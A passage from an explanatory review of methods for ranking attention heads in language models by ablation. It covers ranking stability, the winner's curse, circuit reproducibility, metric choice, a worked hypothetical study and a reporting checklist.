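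Top heads can be stable across samples under attention-based scores too. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), three separate samples of 128 examples produced top-64 lists that shared 50 to 57 heads, in both a Llama and a Qwen model. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) found that 100 examples from one dataset and 250 from another gave the same top eight heads in one layer as the full data. This test is easier to pass because the smaller samples were part of the full data.

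The order within the top group can still change. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, ranked heads for three stages of a pattern-completion task, using prompts with one to ten examples. In two of the stages, only one of Qwen 3-4B's top five heads persisted as the number of examples changed, but four or five of the top ten did. Wessel found that the leading heads mostly changed places with one another. Because the number of examples changed along with the prompts, sampling noise may explain only part of this reordering.

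Exact ties can make rankings look more stable than they are. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), many heads had the same score. The overlap between top-ten lists was high when a fixed rule chose among tied heads, but fell sharply when the choice was random.

### Why the top heads' scores are too high

The head that ranks first usually owes part of its lead to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain that it also makes ordinary confidence intervals for the winner invalid. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the bias, which also applies to heads if the scores are normally distributed:

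expected overstatement = (1 − reliability) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across heads, and κ is the expected maximum of draws from a standard normal distribution, one per head. κ is about 2.6 for 144 heads and 3.2 for 1,000. With 144 heads, a σ of 0.05 and a reliability of 0.6, the top head scores about 0.13 above the average, of which 0.05 is due to sampling noise. If no head had any effect, the top head would still score about 2.6 standard errors above zero and pass an ordinary significance test.

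The remedy is to choose heads on one set of inputs and measure them on another. Huang chose the top five heads for copying on 100 prompts. On the other 100, removing one of the five lowered performance by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads. The evidence that these heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic was much weaker. The difference between the two tasks was 0.139 nats, but in a rerun with 500 examples it fell to 0.056 and was not statistically significant.

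*Copying Before Suppression* used a stricter procedure for the heads that copy the repeated name. It screened heads on one set of prompts, ranked those that passed on a second set, and fixed the list. It then measured the effect on prompts with new names and templates, so a head's chance match with particular wording could not inflate the result.

The benefit of choosing heads separately for each transcript can disappear when each list is based on very little data. Saha Roy compared one list of heads for all transcripts with a separate list for each transcript, which was based on a median of 19 choices of a code's first letter. Copying the outputs of the top eight heads into a run on another patient's note restored 67% of the model's original preference with the shared list, but only 45% with the separate lists. Saha Roy suggests that the separate lists included heads that had mattered by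 chance.

### Circuits from resampled data and changed settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when researchers vary the data or the method. The study, first released in October 2025, scores connections between components, not whole heads, and finds circuits with gradient-based approximations to patching. For each model and task, the researchers repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits:

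| Task | Model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
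| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The bootstrap column averages 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only the agreement in GPT-2 small reaches that threshold. Even that result means little, because the circuit there usually had only one connection.

Bootstrap samples gave less similar circuits than new datasets did, which is odd because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size. The circuits also differed in quality. On IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test and 15% in the new-dataset test. The two tests therefore probably differed in some other way too, such as dataset size.

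Variation between prompts probably can't explain all the instability. When the researchers measured a connection's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. An average over 100 independent prompts would then have a standard error of about 5% of the mean. The gradient approximations were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. Each search also keeps only the connections above a cut-off, so small errors can change the circuit when several connections near the cut-off have almost equal effects.

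Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed sometimes had a larger effect. For IOI in GPT-2 small, switching the rule for combining scores from a sum to a median, or the replacement from a comparison prompt to a mean, left the circuit unchanged. But one alternative gradient method produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the study's reference circuit was only 0.04. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the lowest Jaccard indices were 0.07 on IOI and 0.09 on greater-than. The IOI circuits in that model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts under every setting, so their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that work well.

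For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the researchers varied the data and several settings at once. Across 330 circuits, only 464 of 32,491 possible connections appeared, and 231 of those appeared in at least 10% of circuits. The paper states that seven appeared in over 80%, but its list of frequencies shows only four above 80% and seven above 70%. Because the study gives no separate results for the data and the settings on this task and model, we can't tell how much of the variation came from each.

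The figure of 464 is also evidence of agreement. The reported frequencies imply that the circuits had at least 29 connections on average. If each search had picked 29 at random, the 330 circuits would have included more than 8,000 different connections rather than 464.

Whole heads may be more stable than connections, as in the word-frequency study. The connection from L9H9 to the output appeared in 84% of the circuits, so L9H9 itself was in at least that many.

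## Choosing and reporting a metric, a dataset and a summary statistic

The best combination of metric, replacement, data and average depends on what the ranking of attention heads is for. The table gives a starting combination for each of five common purposes. Experiments support the individual choices in each row, but nobody seems to have tested a whole row against the alternatives.

| Purpose | Metric | Replacement | Data | Summary |
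|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the heads that choose between two answers | Logit difference | Matched comparison prompts, with both noising and denoising | Several templates, plus natural sentences that pose the same choice | Signed average for each template |
| Describe one head's role on all text | Loss and KL divergence | Mean over the same kind of text | A broad sample of whole documents | Mean, plus averages over the most helped and most harmed 1% of tokens |
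| Prune for one task | Loss on the right answer, then accuracy | Zero | Examples like those the smaller model will handle | Signed average, then a joint test of all the removed heads |
| Prune for general use | Loss | Zero | Separate sets for each language, subject and task | Each head's best rank on any set |
| Check that a removal is safe in rare cases | Loss, and the rate of the failure that matters | Whatever the final model will use | A very large sample, plus inputs chosen because they are rare | Worst-k% average, and an upper bound on the failure rate |

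Zero ablation suits pruning because a deleted head writes nothing. If you plan to store the head's average output as a constant, mean ablation is the right test. Swapping in the head's output from a matched prompt is a poor guide to pruning, because it preserves whatever the head writes on both prompts, which pruning would delete.

The last row needs far more data than the others. If removing a head causes a failure on one input in 10,000, a random sample needs about 30,000 independent inputs for a 95% chance of including such a failure. Finding no failures in 1,000 inputs shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

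### Where the published advice differs

Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference and matched prompts, and advise against using probability. They also suggest corrupting different words of the prompt in turn. The main drawback is that someone has to choose the wrong answers and write the matching prompts, which is often impossible for open-ended text. The ranking also leaves out heads that affect both answers equally or behave the same on both prompts.

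Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They also advise checking the two answers' logits separately, because the difference can grow when the right answer's logit rises or when the wrong answer's falls. But more metrics give a researcher more chances to pick a flattering result. Six metrics and 144 heads, for example, produce 864 scores. Naming the main metric before looking at the scores avoids this problem.

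They prefer continuous metrics for exploring, but accept accuracy for confirming a finished circuit, because getting the answer right is in some sense what matters. This works only if accuracy can change when the model gets better or worse at the task. Huang found that GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of arithmetic questions and 99.5% of copying prompts correctly. Removing a head can't lower the arithmetic score, and it could make the model much less confident at copying without changing any answers. The average log probability of the right answer was −7.44 on arithmetic and −0.83 on copying, so it could still fall on both tasks.

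Miller and colleagues don't recommend one combination, but they list six choices that a researcher has to state:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate whole outputs, single connections or full paths;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

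They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They therefore ask for an exact description of the procedure, which takes a paragraph, and for worst-case as well as average results, which requires more data. A single faulty prompt can determine the worst-case result, so it is safer to average the worst 1% of results and read the prompts that produced them.

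Advocates of KL divergence value it because it covers the whole output. Conmy and colleagues proposed it for circuit search in 2023 so that leaving out negative heads would count as an error. However, it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Random disturbances always add to an ablation's KL score, so they don't average out as they do in a signed average.

The choice of metric can determine whether a study is accepted. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes an invented audit of a study on a model that labels patients' symptoms as urgent or not. The study ranks the model's components by their effect on the probability of "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference between the two labels, several of the top components have almost no effect, or a negative one. The auditors reject the study and ask for a new one that uses logits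 or KL divergence.

The logit difference is a sensible choice for a two-way decision, but using KL might repeat the mistake by giving a large score to a component that favours neither label, like head Q in the three-token example. If the hospital's software raised an alarm whenever the probability of "urgent" passed 0.5, the original metric would be close to what the hospital needs.

For whole circuits, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues scores performance and distance from the full model separately. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests that the distance score is also the better choice for explaining unwanted behaviour. But that score can penalise a method for correctly identifying strong negative components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* points out that such a method will include these components in its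 circuits, which can pull performance well below the full model's.

### Standards proposed in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims. It covers whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the chosen components account for, how stable the result is, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use the explanation. Two of its measures are easy to apply to attention heads.

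Coverage is the fraction of inputs on which the size of the effect reaches a threshold, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may have little theoretical basis. Specificity compares the target task with a set of control tasks:

specificity = |average effect on the target task| / sum of |average effect| over the target and control tasks

Specificity should be reported with the raw effects because it doesn't show how large they are. A head with an effect of 0.01 nats on the target task and no effect on other tasks gets a perfect score of 1, while a head with an effect of 2 nats on the target task and 1 nat on each of two control tasks gets 0.5.

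A more practical model comes from Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers questions about images, by how much attention each head paid to the relevant part of an image. Then they changed one choice at a time and counted how many of the top 100 heads stayed the same:

| What changed | Heads kept, out of 100 |
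|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the data) | 96 to 99 |
| The images (comics or photographs) | 84 |
| The kind of question | 55 |
| The tokens whose attention they measured | 49 |

The last three figures are medians computed from attention scores, so ablation rankings might respond differently. The layout is still worth copying because the split halves show how much of each change is noise.

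Kadir and Sonntag also show why one random set of heads is a poor control. They pushed the attention of 100 heads towards one part of an image and measured how much the model's answer shifted towards that part, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so a researcher who used only one could make almost any chosen set look good or bad. They recommend using many random sets, matched by layer and by how much attention the heads pay to images.

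### An invented study

Suppose a group wants to know which of a model's 144 heads help it choose between two names. The group collects 400 sentences from 20 templates and 400 passages from different news articles. In each one, the next word is one of two names that appeared earlier.

The group ablates a head by replacing its output with the head's average output over a separate sample of web text. Using the same average for both datasets keeps the replacement from changing along with the data.

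The two metrics are the logit difference between the names and the loss on the right name. Both are computed from the same logits, so the study needs 145 × 800 = 116,000 runs of the model, including the intact runs. That is manageable for a small model. Huang's main experiment, with 144 heads and 400 prompts, took 199 seconds on an Apple M5 processor without a GPU.

The group ranks the heads on each combination of metric and dataset, measures split-half reliability, and bootstraps the ranks by resampling whole templates and articles. Head J ranks 3rd by logit difference on the templates (95% interval 2nd to 5th) and 90th by loss on the news (95% interval 61st to 115th), so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the difference.

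Both the metric and the data differ between those two ranks. The other two rankings help to separate them:

| Likely cause | Templates, logit difference | Templates, loss | News, logit difference | News, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 3 | 88 | 5 | 90 |
| Data | 3 | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Both together | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

If the metric is responsible, the group can use the data it already has and look at the two names' logits separately. Suppose removing J raises the wrong name's logit by 0.8 and changes nothing else. If the wrong name had a probability of 0.014, the loss rises by only ln(1 + 0.014 × (e^0.8 − 1)) = 0.017 nats. J then matters for choosing between the names but hardly matters for predicting the next word, and both ranks are correct. The "both together" pattern could arise if the wrong name has a substantial probability on the templates but is very unlikely in the news.

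Now suppose the ranks match the "data" row. Removing J lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.85 on the templates and 0.03 on the news. The group looks at J's per-example effects and finds that they average 0.95 on 12 of the news passages and 0.002 on the other 388. With a threshold of 0.5, J's coverage of the news is 3%. The wrong name occurs twice in every template sentence and in each of those 12 passages, but it does so in only one of the other 388.

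J may therefore respond to repeated names. But the group noticed this in the passages with the largest effects, so it has to test the idea on new ones. It finds 200 more news passages in which the wrong name occurs twice and makes a second version of each, replacing the second mention with a pronoun. Then it ablates J on both versions.

| Effect with the name repeated | Effect with the pronoun | Best explanation |
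|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | J depends on the repetition, which is rare in news |
| Large | Large | J depends on something else in these passages, such as how close the names are |
| Near zero | Near zero | The pattern was chance, or other heads make up for J |

If the group got the last result, it would need to do one more run, first removing the heads that rank highest on the news and then removing J as well. A large extra effect from removing J would mean that those heads had been masking J's contribution.

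Suppose the effects are 0.88 and 0.04. J then seems to do the same job in both datasets, and it ranks 90th on the news because few passages require that job. An explanation of how the model chooses names should include J. Someone pruning the model for news could remove J with little average effect, but predictions would get worse on about 3% of these passages.

### What to report

Details that seem minor can change the result. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a gradient-based search with no random steps of its own produced different circuits when only the names in the IOI prompts were changed. Changing the order of the heads within each layer had a similar effect on another search method.

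A paper's description of its method can also differ from its code, as in the faulty ablation that Huang found. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes judging interpretability research by running the code, with a checklist that covers indexing, metric formulas, patching logic and data handling.

Even when their code is correct, researchers have assumptions to state. *Position* (2026) notes that the effect of a patch may travel through parallel pathways, and that an ablation may have no effect because the information is spread over many components. An audit of ten papers found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, although the sample was too small and selective to show how common the omission is.

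The most useful thing to publish is probably the per-example effects. In the invented study, these come to 115,200 numbers per metric, which fit in less than half a megabyte. Another group could use them to calculate any average, quantile or bootstrap interval without running the model. To let that group reproduce the ranking from scratch, a paper should also give:

- the exact model version and the code, including where in the attention layer the ablation happens;
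- the metric's formula, the wrong answers and the token positions scored;
- the replacement values, with the comparison prompts or the reference set behind them;
- the prompts themselves, with any filters and random seeds;
- the rule for averaging, including what happens to negative effects and whether ratios come before or after the average;
- the scores of all the heads, with split-half reliability and the bootstrap results that Méloux and colleagues want to make routine;
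- which data the authors used to choose heads and which to test them, and how many random sets they used as controls.
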